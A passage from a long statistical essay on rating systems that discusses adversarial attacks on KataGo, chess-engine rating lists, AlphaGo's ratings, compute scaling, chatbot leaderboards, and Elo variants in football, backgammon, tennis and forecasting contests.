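The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The percentages don't measure progress exactly, because the attackers had different amounts of training. Still, the repairs clearly made attacks harder, though none stopped new attacks. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

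Over the nine rounds of repair, with at least 16 visits, each repaired program usually beat all the earlier attackers, and most new attackers beat the current program and all earlier versions. A single rating could therefore account for most of these results by ranking attackers and repaired programs in alternating order. The cycle appears only when we add an ordinary player who loses to every version of KataGo and beats the attackers.

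Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play training. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters attacks on ring-shaped groups, so it gets little training in evaluating them. They suggest training against a much wider variety of opponents.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still far stronger than people who play normally. In July 2026, it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, who received two handicap stones. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says a handicap was necessary because humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the stones at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that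 Shin lost the first game badly and won the other two. In the second game, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, then protected his lead.

A month later, the former world number one Ke Jie said that he could now beat the best programs by playing like an idiot. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described chaotic moves that draw the program along until it collapses. He said that this works even after giving it nine stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known the method. That last claim can't be checked, but the one about nine stones agrees with Pelrine's games. The most recent detailed measurements are from 2024, so it is unclear how well the newest KataGo would resist a newly trained attacker, but nothing since then suggests that anyone has solved the problem.

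### Ordinary opponents and chosen ones

None of this shows that cycles are large in ordinary human pools. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* tested the Bradley-Terry model on online games by 185,000 chess players and 426,000 Go players. If the model were right, adding the two ratings separately would not improve predictions based on the rating difference, but it did in both games. This can happen without any cycles, for example if the same rating gap gives the higher-rated player a bigger advantage among strong players than among weak ones, as it does in European Go ratings.

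A more direct comparison is between Elo and a version of mElo. The measure is the average penalty for wrong predictions, where 0.693 is the penalty for always predicting 50%:

| | Elo | mElo | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.6391 | 0.6387 | 0.6308 |
| Go | 0.6443 | 0.6372 | 0.6321 |

In chess, mElo's advantage over Elo is tiny, about what we would gain by correcting an error of 10 rating points in every even game. Its advantage is larger in Go, but TrueSkill, which cannot represent cycles, predicts better than mElo in both games. Tracking the uncertainty of each rating seems to improve predictions more than allowing for cycles, so a federation would gain little by trying to include them. This doesn't prove that human cycles are small, since most players have too few games for mElo to learn much about their styles. Bertrand and colleagues likewise argue that real games are mostly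 transitive, though not additive.

The attack on KataGo worked so well because KataGo never changed. The attacker's training took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one powerful graphics processor, and KataGo kept making the same kind of mistake. A human would become suspicious after losing that way a few times, and chess players who prepare for a particular opponent have to expect that the opponent will prepare too.

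On a rating list that includes both people and fixed programs, someone who learns the ring attack can gain points by beating a program without getting any better against people. Their rating will then overstate how well they do against everyone else.

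## Ratings of chess and Go programs

Few rating lists include both people and programs. Chess engines play almost all their games against each other, and volunteers publish separate lists of their ratings. The best engines on these lists are roughly 800 to 1,200 points above Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882. These gaps don't reliably predict the result of a match against Carlsen, because the engines' ratings come from games without human players.

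### How testers make an engine list

The engine games that Berg analysed came from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL). Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, names six active testers. They work roughly like this:

1. They choose a time limit and adjust it for the speed of each computer, so that every game is equivalent to one played on the same Intel processor.
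2. Each new version of an engine plays a series of games against established engines.
3. A program called BayesElo finds the ratings that best explain all the games at once.
4. A constant added to every rating sets the overall level of the list.

A released version never improves or declines, so the testers don't need a K-factor. They also have far more games per player than any human federation. The blitz list that CCRL (2026) calculated on 16 May used 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs:

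| Place | Engine | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | 10 |
| 2 | Torch v4 | 3785 | 14 |
| 3 | Obsidian 16.0 | 3778 | 13 |
| 4 | PlentyChess 6.0.2 | 3775 | 13 |
| 100 | Cheng 4.48 | 3453 | 10 |

The top 22 engines were within 64 points of each other, so even with this many games the exact order is uncertain.

### One engine, several ratings

Stockfish's rating depends heavily on the list:

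| List | Version | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| CCRL, 40 moves in 15 minutes (November 2026) | current | about 3650 |
| CCRL blitz (May 2026) | 17.1 | 3792 |
| CCRL Chess960 (September 2026) | 18 | 4093 |
| CCRL Chess324 (September 2026) | 18 | 3829 |
| CEGT, 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move (February 2026) | 18 | 3612 |

(Chess324 shuffles the pieces but leaves the kings and rooks on their usual squares. The last figure, for Stockfish on one processor, comes from Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, which reports on another volunteer list.)

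In the forum thread *Real engine ELO*, De Billoëz (2026) asked why Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3800 points in blitz but only 3600 in rapid, when an engine plays better with more time. John Kominek, who runs his own engine tests, replied that the two lists are unconnected pools, so neither rating was wrong. Longer games also bring the engines' ratings closer together, because better play produces more draws.

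The two lists for shuffled chess show how much of the difference is just the constant. Sixteen engine versions appear on both:

| Engine | Chess960 | Chess324 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 | 3822 | 279 |
| Stockfish 18 | 4093 | 3829 | 264 |
| Berserk 14 | 4040 | 3764 | 276 |
| Dragon 3.3 | 3998 | 3734 | 264 |
| Icarus 1.1 | 3980 | 3704 | 276 |

Fifteen of the sixteen programs are rated 264 to 286 points higher on the Chess960 list than on the other list, and Halogen 16 is rated 187 points higher. Stockfish leads Dragon by 95 points on both lists. Subtracting about 275 points from every Chess960 rating would make the two lists nearly match.

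Adding a constant to one list's ratings won't always make them match another's, because some lists spread the same engines over a wider range. Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, says that the CCRL and CEGT lists roughly agree around 3500, but that CCRL's ratings are 200 to 250 points higher for engines as strong as good amateurs. Kaufman attributes this to the testers' software, since CCRL uses BayesElo and CEGT uses Ordo. An engine 1,100 points below the top on CCRL's list would be about 1,325 below it on CEGT's.

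This may partly explain why favourites in Berg's engine games scored more than the Elo formula predicts. If CCRL's rating gaps are all too narrow by the same proportion, a 200-point gap should be about 241 points. That would explain about half of the 80 points in Berg's example that White's advantage does not.

### Matching engines to people

The Swedish Chess Computer Association tried for years to keep its list in line with human ratings. According to the figures Kominek quotes, it lowered the whole list seven times between 1985 and 2000, by about 280 points in total. He thinks the games against people that it relied on were poorer evidence than anyone would have liked.

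Today's engines are too strong to be rated by that method. If a grandmaster lost a match to an engine 100–0, the score would fit a rating gap of 1,000 points and one of 2,000 almost equally well.

Engine enthusiasts have therefore used rough conversions based on older programs. Kai Laskos, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, estimated roughly that one CCRL point is worth 0.70 FIDE points and that the two scales meet at 2800. That would turn Stockfish's 3650 into about 3,400. A contributor to *CCRL scaling versus human player* thought that even engines rated 2700 by CCRL would be above 2800 on FIDE's scale. Deep Fritz 10, which beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, is rated only 2830 by CCRL, and it won although Kramnik could practise against a copy beforehand and see its opening book during the games. A conversion tested near 2800 is weak evidence for how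 to convert a rating of 3650.

### The AlphaGo ratings

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compares the ratings of four versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. The fourth version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games against itself.

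| Program | Rating | Lead over the next program | Predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 327 | 6.6 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 | 627 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 | 31 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | – | – |

These ratings came from games at five seconds a move. Zero and Master then played a 100-game match with two-hour time controls. The 327-point gap predicts a score of 86.8%, or about 87 wins for Zero. Zero won 89, which corresponds to a gap of 363 points. Chance typically moves the score of such a match by 3.4 wins, so 89 is well within the range expected from chance.

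(The formula printed in the paper has e in place of 10, which would predict only 69 wins. That seems to be a slip, because the paper also equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning, as the usual formula nearly does.)

The larger gaps are much less certain. If Master loses to Lee once in 628 games, measuring the gap accurately takes thousands of games. Zero beat Lee 100–0, but a player 600 points ahead has about a 4% chance of doing that, so the score shows little more than that the gap was probably above 600. The Zero that played that match was also an earlier version, trained for three days instead of forty.

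The ratings measure each program together with the hardware it ran on. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master each ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised processors, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 of them spread over many machines.

Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when they calculated the ratings, because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". But five games are too few to place AlphaGo precisely on the human scale. A 4–1 win corresponds to a gap of 241 points, but it is statistically compatible with the winner being anywhere from 160 points weaker to 900 points stronger. So 5,185 measures strength relative to a small pool of programs, and comparing it with a human's Go rating or with Stockfish's 3650 would be a mistake.

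### Long chains and self-play

Suppose a developer makes twenty improvements to a program, and each new version scores 60% against the one before. Each improvement adds about 70 points, for a total gain of 1,409 points. The last version should beat the original with odds of 3,325 to 1, although no single match was very one-sided.

Random errors in such a chain partly cancel. With 400 games per match and no draws, each step has a standard error of about 18 points, and the total over 20 steps has a standard error of about 79. A small bias is worse because it adds up over the steps. If 5 of the 70 points gained in each step reflect an advantage only against the previous version, the total overstates the program's strength against other opponents by 100 points.

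Self-play makes this kind of bias likely, because a program trained against copies of itself learns to punish its own typical mistakes, which other opponents may not make. Selecting networks by their match results adds to the problem. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. An equally good network would pass about 2% of the time by luck, so adding up the winning margins of the networks that passed would overstate the progress. DeepMind also tested its networks against older programs with fixed ratings, a sensible safeguard.

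Kominek found a large self-play distortion in an experiment that involved no training at all. He described it in De Billoëz's thread:

1. Several Stockfish versions played each other while searching up to 262,144 positions per move. This put them all on one scale.
2. Above that limit, each version played only against itself, with one copy searching more positions than the other. He kept doubling the search until it reached 537 million positions per move.
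3. He calculated ratings from all the games.

The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 rose above 4000 and showed no sign of levelling off, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. Kominek had no doubt that Stockfish 15.1 would easily beat Stockfish 10 in a real match, even though the ratings put the older versions 400 points higher. Stockfish 10 was also rated above Stockfish 11, although Stockfish 11 beat it at the highest setting, with 123 wins, 475 draws and 50 losses.

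The old versions kept beating weaker copies of themselves, while the newer ones, which evaluate positions with a neural network, could usually draw against stronger copies. Each chain was accurate for its own version, but the chains could not be compared with each other because no games connected them at the top. Kominek's remedy was to play many more games between different versions at every level.

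### What a doubling of computation is worth

A faster engine can search more moves ahead in the same time. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson's experiments with the chess machine Belle showed that searching one move deeper, counting each side's moves separately, added about 200 rating points. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) uses this result to explain why chess programs improved steadily for decades. Each extra move multiplies the number of positions to search, and computers got faster by a similar factor every few years.

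*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) measured how ratings rose with computing power in chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. The team behind Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had planned on 200 points for ten times the speed. However, software also improved between 1957 and 2019, so some of the 242 points may be due to better programming.

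Testing one program at two speeds avoids that problem. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a formula from Stockfish's developers:

rating gain = 143 × ln(speed-up)

A doubling is therefore worth 99 points. Kominek's data show a much smaller gain for deeper searches. Stockfish 11 searching 537 million positions per move scored 56.4% against itself searching 268 million, a gain of 45 points.

For Go, we can make a rough estimate from the AlphaGo Zero paper. AlphaGo Zero's neural network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move to which it gave the highest probability, and 5,185 with a five-second search. That search examined between 10,000 and 20,000 continuations, about 14 doublings from a single continuation. Dividing the 2,130-point difference by 14 gives about 150 points per doubling, though the first few doublings probably added much more than the last.

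| Program | What doubled | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (planning estimate) | speed | 60 |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | computing power | 73 |
| Stockfish (developers' formula) | speed | 99 |
| Stockfish 11, very deep search | positions per move | 45 |
| AlphaGo Zero | continuations per move | about 150 |
| Hex programs | training | about 150 |

The Hex figure comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, in which ten times the training was worth 500 points.

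The two figures give very different estimates. De Billoëz also asked how much an engine gains from 180 seconds a move instead of 5. That is 36 times as long, or 5.2 doublings, which is worth about 510 points at 99 per doubling and 230 at 45. Stockfish gained up to 44 points between versions 18 and 19 in the developers' own tests. This equals a 36% increase in speed by their formula, but would equal a full doubling at the depth of Kominek's test.

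If each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, each further point takes more computation than the last. At 73 points per doubling, a lead of 400 points takes 45 times the computation, and at 45 points per doubling it takes nearly 500 times. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a constant gain per doubling makes the Bradley-Terry strength s a power law in computation. With 242 points for every tenfold increase, s grows as computation to the power 242/400, or 0.6. Engines might go on improving this way for a very long time, but this would barely change their results against humans, because they already win virtually every game.

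More training also eventually adds little to a program's rating if nothing else changes. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that learned from self-play on a limited budget. The program levelled off at similar strengths whether it used 64 or 400 searches per move. More training might have added tens of points, but the program was still roughly 400 points below the upper estimate for Stockfish 13, an engine from 2021. The paper suggests that closing the gap would probably require changes such as a larger network or more search during self-play.

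### How far from perfect play?

Hex on small boards is one of the few games in which we can see program ratings reach their limit. Ratings climbed steadily with more training, then went flat when the programs played perfectly. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven. The climb was nearly straight until close to the top, so in a larger game we can't infer much from steady progress about how close programs are to the limit.

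In chess, draws make the limit lower than it sounds. If an engine can always draw a certain share of its games, even a perfect opponent can only win the rest:

| Games the engine always draws | Perfect opponent's best score | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
| 75% | 62.5% | 89 points |
| 90% | 55% | 35 points |

Kominek thinks this is why the newer Stockfish versions levelled off near 3600 in his experiment, since they had in effect solved some of the 324 opening positions. On CCRL's blitz list, the leading engines draw between 75% and 90% of their games. If they drew as often against a perfect player, they would be rated less than 100 points below it. Nobody can run that match, and a perfect player might find wins that other engines miss. The gap also depends on the openings, because harder starting positions leave more room for mistakes.

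Go players prefer to estimate the distance from perfect play in handicap stones. Dave de Vos guessed that a perfect player could give a world champion three or four stones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo won two games out of three against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Together these figures would put KataGo one or two stones short of perfect play, but that estimate rests on a guess and three games. It also applies only to ordinary opponents, since KataGo has played much further from perfectly against a program trained to exploit its blind spots.

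### Language models at the chessboard

General-purpose language models can also play chess, and people have tried to rate them since 2025. In August that year, Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, held a knockout tournament for eight models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed that o3 played at about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800. A rating gap of 400 predicts a score of about 3.6 out of 4, so the result fits his guess, but it would also fit much smaller gaps.

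These ratings depend on Kaggle's rule for illegal moves, which language models sometimes suggest. Each model had four attempts at a legal move before it forfeited the game. With fewer attempts, some models would have lost more games without playing any worse. The 2025 figures are also out of date, since the leading companies have released much more capable models.

The website LMArena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, uses the same mathematics to rank chatbots. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site treats each vote as a game and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the results, so a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of votes. The main criticism is that people vote for the answer they like, which may be longer, friendlier or better formatted without being more accurate. Companies can also pick their best result.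 *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If the ratings of 27 equally good versions each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average.

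## Elo forecasts in other games and against other methods

The same formula can rank chatbots and chess players because nothing in it is specific to chess. Anyone who applies it to a new game still has to choose a constant and decide what counts as one result and whether to adjust for conditions such as playing at home. Football, backgammon and tennis show how much these choices matter.

### International football

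FIFA, the world football federation, adopted an Elo formula for its ranking of men's national teams in August 2018:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/600))

In FIFA's example, a team rated 1300 beats one rated 1500 in a continental qualifier. The winner's expected score was 32% and K is 25, so it gains 17 points and the other team loses 17.

The constant of 600 makes each football point smaller than a chess point, so 200 football points equal 133 chess points. It doesn't make football less predictable than chess. K shrinks in the same proportion. FIFA sets K by the importance of the match, from 25 for a qualifier to 60 for the last rounds of a World Cup, which correspond to about 17 and 40 in chess. By the earlier formula for K, a team must play about 42 qualifiers before its rating reflects 63% of a change in its strength. That takes most countries several years, which helps explain why Szczecinski found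 that most teams' ratings had not converged.

FIFA's men's formula ignores home advantage because D depends only on the two ratings. The usual remedy is to add a fixed number of points to the host's rating, as chess statisticians do for White. If playing at home is worth 100 points, the host should score 59% against an equally rated team, but the formula predicts 50%, so the host gains an average of 2.4 extra points per qualifier. A return match cancels this gain, but a country that hosts most of its matches keeps it. FIFA's women's ranking does allow for the venue. In that ranking, a lead of 72 points means a 60% chance on neutral ground, which fits a constant of 400 in the Elo formula.

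The men's formula also gives the same credit for a 1–0 win as for a 7–0 win. Kenneth Regan, interviewed by Krunic (2024) in *Will it become fair enough?*, gives an example from American football. The Buffalo Bills, rated 1658, hosted the New England Patriots, rated 1398. The 260-point gap gave the Bills about an 82% chance of winning, and they won 27–21. Their six-point margin was smaller than the bookmakers' points spread, so the score was some evidence against the Bills that a rule based only on wins would not use.

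FIFA's ranking for esports does use the margin. A simple way to do this is to multiply K by a number that grows with the margin, but favourites tend to win by more than they lose by, and that creates a bias. Take a favourite with an accurate expected score of 76%, and let the multiplier average 1.5 in its wins and 1.2 in its losses. Its average change per match is then

0.76 × 0.24 × 1.5K - 0.24 × 0.76 × 1.2K = 0.055K

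The favourite keeps gaining rating points even though the prediction was right, and the rating gap grows too wide. A system that uses margins of victory therefore has to reduce the multiplier when the favourite wins.

When a match is decided by a penalty shoot-out, FIFA counts the winner's score as 0.75 and the loser's as 0.5, which add up to 1.25 instead of 1. If two equally rated teams settle a World Cup final this way, the winner gains 15 points and the other team loses none.

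### Backgammon

Dice decide many single games of backgammon, so players usually play a match to a fixed number of points. FIBS, an internet server that opened in 1992, put the match length N into the curve:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D√N/2000))

| Match length | Constant in place of 400 | Expected score at a gap of 200 | Gap needed for 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,000 | 56% | 1,000 |
| 5 points | 894 | 63% | 447 |
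| 9 points | 667 | 67% | 333 |
| 25 points | 400 | 76% | 200 |

The square root comes from the way luck averages out:

1. The stronger player's average lead grows in proportion to the length of the match.
2. The variance of the luck also grows in proportion to length, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root.
3. The lead measured in standard deviations, which determines the winning chance, therefore grows as √N.

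This is an approximation. A single game can be worth several points, and the match stops when someone reaches N.

After an N-point match, FIBS changes an experienced player's rating by 4√N × (S - E), so the maximum change is five times as large for a 25-point match as for a one-point match. The maximum likelihood argument for Elo's rule gives the same √N factor, because the slope of the log-probability is S - E divided by a number proportional to the constant in the curve, and that constant is inversely proportional to √N.

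### Tennis

Official tennis rankings add up points from the previous 52 weeks of tournaments. CNRS News points out that beating the world number one earns no more than beating a series of weaker opponents to reach the same round. Elo ratings for tennis correct this with the ordinary chess curve and its constant of 400. The statistics website FiveThirtyEight used a K-factor that falls with the number m of matches a player has played:

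K = 250 / (m + 5)^0.4

It starts at 131 and falls to 39 after 100 matches and 21 after 500.

Men play best of five sets at the major tournaments and best of three elsewhere, which raises the same problem as match length in backgammon. If a player wins each set independently with probability p, the chances of winning the match are

best of three: p²(3 - 2p)

best of five: p³(10 - 15p + 6p²)

In best-of-three-set matches, a 200-point favourite wins 76% of the time, which requires a 68% chance of winning each set. With the same chance per set, the player wins 81% of best-of-five matches, the rate Elo predicts for a 253-point gap. The effective gap is 1.27 times as large, close to the factor of √(5/3), or 1.29, given by the backgammon rule.

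### Luck, depth and the range of ratings

The number of class intervals between a beginner and the best player seems to measure how deep a game is. A class interval is a rating gap at which the stronger player scores about 76%. Chess ratings on the American scale start at 100, about 14 class intervals below Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882, although the two numbers come from different rating lists.

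But the count depends on luck as well as on how many levels of skill players can reach. If a coin toss decided half of all chess games, Carlsen would score at most 75% against a beginner, which corresponds to a rating difference of less than one class interval. There would still be just as much to learn about chess, and a long enough match would still show who was better. Tic-tac-toe also has a narrow range, even though it involves no luck, because most adults can draw every game.

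The number of class intervals also depends on what counts as one contest. In backgammon, a 1,000-point range of ratings covers one class interval in one-point matches and five in 25-point matches. If chess were played in best-of-three matches without draws, a player would need to win only 68% of games to win 76% of matches. A class interval would then shrink from 200 points to 132, and chess would have 21 of them instead of 14.

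Go players often regard their long ladder of ranks as a sign of depth. The number of class intervals on it varies enormously between rating systems. The Elo values per rank given earlier imply these totals between 20 kyu and 7 dan:

| System | Class intervals |
|---|---|
| American | 35 |
| KGS | about 22 |
| European, before 2021 | 18 |
| European, since 2021 | 10 |
| OGS | 8 |

The European total fell from 18 to 10 when the federation changed its formula, although nobody's play had changed. The new formula is the best basis for a comparison with chess because it fits real results much better. If a world champion is three or four stones short of perfect play, as Dave de Vos guessed, the formula gives 14 to 16 class intervals between a 30 kyu beginner and the champion.

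That is about the same as in chess, though neither figure is precise. Few results exist for Go players near 30 kyu. Chess ratings have exaggerated the differences between weak players, but frequent draws shorten the scale near the top. So these figures are not good evidence that Go is much deeper than chess. The larger totals for Go come from curves that overestimate the value of a stone to weak players.

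### How to score a forecast

To compare Elo with another method, we need a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Two are common, where p is the predicted score and S the actual one:

log loss = -(S × ln(p) + (1 - S) × ln(1 - p))

Brier score = (p - S)²

At the Capablanca Memorial in June 2010, Nigel Short had White against Lázaro Bruzon. Elo gave Short an expected score of 56%, and a rival method gave him 62%. Short won, so the rival gets the smaller penalty:

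| Forecast | Log loss, Short wins | Log loss, Short loses | Brier, Short wins | Brier, Short loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.580 | 0.821 | 0.194 | 0.314 |
| 62% | 0.478 | 0.968 | 0.144 | 0.384 |

Both penalties reward honesty. If a player really wins with probability q and there are no draws, the average Brier score of a forecast p is

(p - q)² + q(1 - q)

The first part is zero only when p equals q. The second part comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove, and is usually far larger. For a favourite who should win 76% of games, luck contributes 0.182, and forecasting 72% instead adds only 0.0016. Good and mediocre methods therefore get similar scores, and it takes thousands of games to tell them apart.

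Log loss penalizes forecasts that are certain but wrong more heavily than the Brier score does. FIDE's table gives the higher-rated player a 100% expected score when the rating difference exceeds 735 points, so one upset at such a gap would produce an infinite log loss, but a Brier score of 1 for that game.

### The Kaggle contests

Jeff Sonas ran two public contests on Kaggle to find out whether anyone could forecast chess results better than Elo. The first ran from August to November 2010. Contestants received 65,053 games covering 100 months and had to predict the results of 7,809 games from the next five months. According to *Can you out-predict Elo?* (Sonas, 2010), those games were between players rated at least 2200.

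The contest compared each player's total score for a month with the predicted total, rather than scoring individual games, and took the square root of the average squared error (Ferreira, 2010, *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games based on Historical Data*). If a player was expected to score 2.2 points and scored 3, the error was 0.8. Errors in opposite directions for the same player within a month cancelled out.

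At half-time the best entries were more than 8% better than Elo, databuff (2010) reported in *Elo Chess Rating System Topped By Proposed Replacements*. Elo finished 141st out of 258 teams, as Sonas (2011) notes in *The Deloitte/FIDE Chess Rating Challenge*. Yet the winner kept most of Elo's model. Sismanis (2010), in *How I won the "Chess Ratings – Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition*, describes a system with one rating per player, the logistic curve and a constant for White, which came out at 34.7 points. He looked for the ratings that minimise

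(sum of weighted squared errors) + 0.77 × (sum of (r - a)²)

Here r is a player's rating, and a is the average rating of that player's opponents, with recent games counting more. The first sum also gives more weight to recent games, with a game from month 50 counting a quarter as much as one from month 100. The second sum pulls each rating towards those of the player's opponents, on the grounds that tournaments mostly bring together players of similar strength. The rating of someone who wins two games against opponents rated 2300 therefore ends up somewhat above 2300, and rises much further only with more evidence.

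This pull mattered because players had few games each, and flexible models fitted chance results as if they reflected skill. Contestants could see their scores on a fifth of the games to be predicted, and many methods that did well on that sample predicted the rest poorly. Sismanis found his winning method in under four weeks, then abandoned it for more complicated ones because of misleading public scores.

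The winner's official error was 0.69477, and Ferreira came fourth with 0.69576. After the results were public, Ferreira found settings for his method that would have scored 0.69443 and won. The contest is good evidence that Elo ratings can be improved, but the top scores were too close to show reliably which method is best.

The second contest, from February to May 2011, was much larger. It provided about 1.84 million games by 54,000 players for training, and scored predictions of some 88,000 later games one by one with log loss. Sonas reported that Tim Salimans, a doctoral student with no connection to chess, won with a method inspired by TrueSkill and the leading entries of 2010, and that Elo came 80th out of 189.

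Some contestants had exploited the fact that the pairings in a Swiss tournament reveal something about the results, because players who are winning meet stronger opponents. Sonas closed this loophole for a further test on 112,837 games from April to June 2010. The average of the two best methods' predictions had a loss of 0.248, compared with 0.257 for Elo. These figures are consistent with base-ten logarithms, for which a constant forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.301. Elo therefore improved on the constant forecast by 0.044 and the combined method by 0.053, about a fifth more.

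That is a large difference, equal to the gain from correcting an error of about 70 rating points in every even game. Elo can still forecast a single event better. When Boris Gelfand won the 2011 Candidates matches, three of the top methods had given average odds of 35 to 1 against him, while Elo had given 28 to 1.

Sami, who finished second, estimated some rating gaps separately for each pair of players. He argued that ratings alone could not predict games between Alexei Shirov and Garry Kasparov, because Shirov never beat Kasparov although their ratings were close. His entry combined many methods, so the contest result doesn't show how much this one helped.

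Regan objects that most of the contest systems use information beyond the current ratings and the latest results, so players can no longer follow their ratings game by game. A separate prize for a practical system went to an improved version of Glicko. Sonas praised its simplicity, but FIDE still uses Elo's rule.

### Eight games that don't fit the model

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, the 2025 study that tested the Bradley-Terry model on chess and Go, also covered six other sets of results: professional tennis, Scrabble, the video game StarCraft, the board game renju, the card game Hearthstone and votes between chatbots. The main test worked like this:

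1. Split the games at random into two halves.
2. Estimate every player's rating from the first half.
3. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the second half, with and without the two earlier ratings as extra terms.

The extra terms would be useless if the model were true, but they improved the fit by more than chance could explain in six of the eight datasets. The test did not reject the model for the other two, Hearthstone and chatbots, but a second version with terms that can represent cycles rejected it for both.

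With millions of games, a test can detect errors too small to matter. In chess, the extra terms reduced the log loss by about 0.0002 per game, equivalent to correcting an error of 6 or 7 rating points in every even game. In Go, the reduction was about 0.015, equivalent to 60 points. If the Go data include handicap games, they may partly explain the larger reduction, since the basic model doesn't adjust for handicap stones.

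The study then compared forecasts of each next game. Its version of mElo gave each player eight numbers. A "pairwise" method used only the two players' previous results against each other, plus ten imaginary games split evenly between them.

| Game | Games per player | Elo | mElo | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
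| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbots | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Elo had the lowest loss of the three methods in every game except Hearthstone. In chess and Go, mElo beat Elo but lost to TrueSkill. The losses don't rank the games by luck, because close pairings also make results hard to predict. Scrabble players, for instance, were the most likely to meet opponents of similar strength.

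A method's loss has two parts: the loss that the best fixed ratings would have had if they were known from the start, and regret, which is the extra loss from having to learn the ratings along the way. A more flexible model lowers the first part and usually raises the second. The tennis data contain 190,230 matches but 26 million possible pairs of players, so the pairwise method almost never has a past result between the two players to use.

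A theorem limits Elo's average regret per game to a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T is the number of games. This holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false and players' strengths change, provided that the step size suits the number of games. No such guarantee is known for mElo.

Simulations supported this account. The researchers generated 100,000 games from models that were transitive but not additive. With 1,000 players, or 200 games each, Elo predicted well even though its model was wrong. With 100 players, or 2,000 games each, the flexible methods could predict better than Elo. When strengths changed and players met opponents of similar rating, mElo's predictions became much worse, while Elo's were still reasonably good.

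Forecasts that are good on average don't guarantee that Elo ranks players correctly. In one of the study's examples, player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, and the results of all five players are strongly transitive. But players 2 and 3 never meet, and player 3 mostly beats a very weak opponent whom player 2 never plays. Elo therefore rates player 3 about 640 points higher and would give player 2 a 2% chance of beating player 3.

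### When a more complex model is worth using

The formula for the Brier score gives a rough idea of how much data a special case needs. Suppose Elo's forecast for a particular pair is wrong by δ. That adds δ² to the average penalty. A forecast from the pair's own record of n games adds about q(1 - q)/n, so the record is better only when n exceeds q(1 - q)/δ². For two evenly matched players and no draws, that means:

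| Error in Elo's forecast | Games needed between the pair |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 278 |
| 5 percentage points | 100 |
| 10 percentage points | 25 |

Few pairs of human players play 100 games against each other, so a sensible forecaster would start from the ratings and gradually adjust the forecast using the pair's own results.

Models with several numbers per player make most sense for a small set of fixed competitors with thousands of games each. The competitors in the Hearthstone data are 27 types of deck, some of which are naturally good against particular others. Go programs are similar, and the cycle involving KataGo is far too large for one rating per program to fit. But having many games per competitor isn't enough. The chatbots had the most, and mElo still gained nothing because even its best fit was hardly better than the Bradley-Terry model's.

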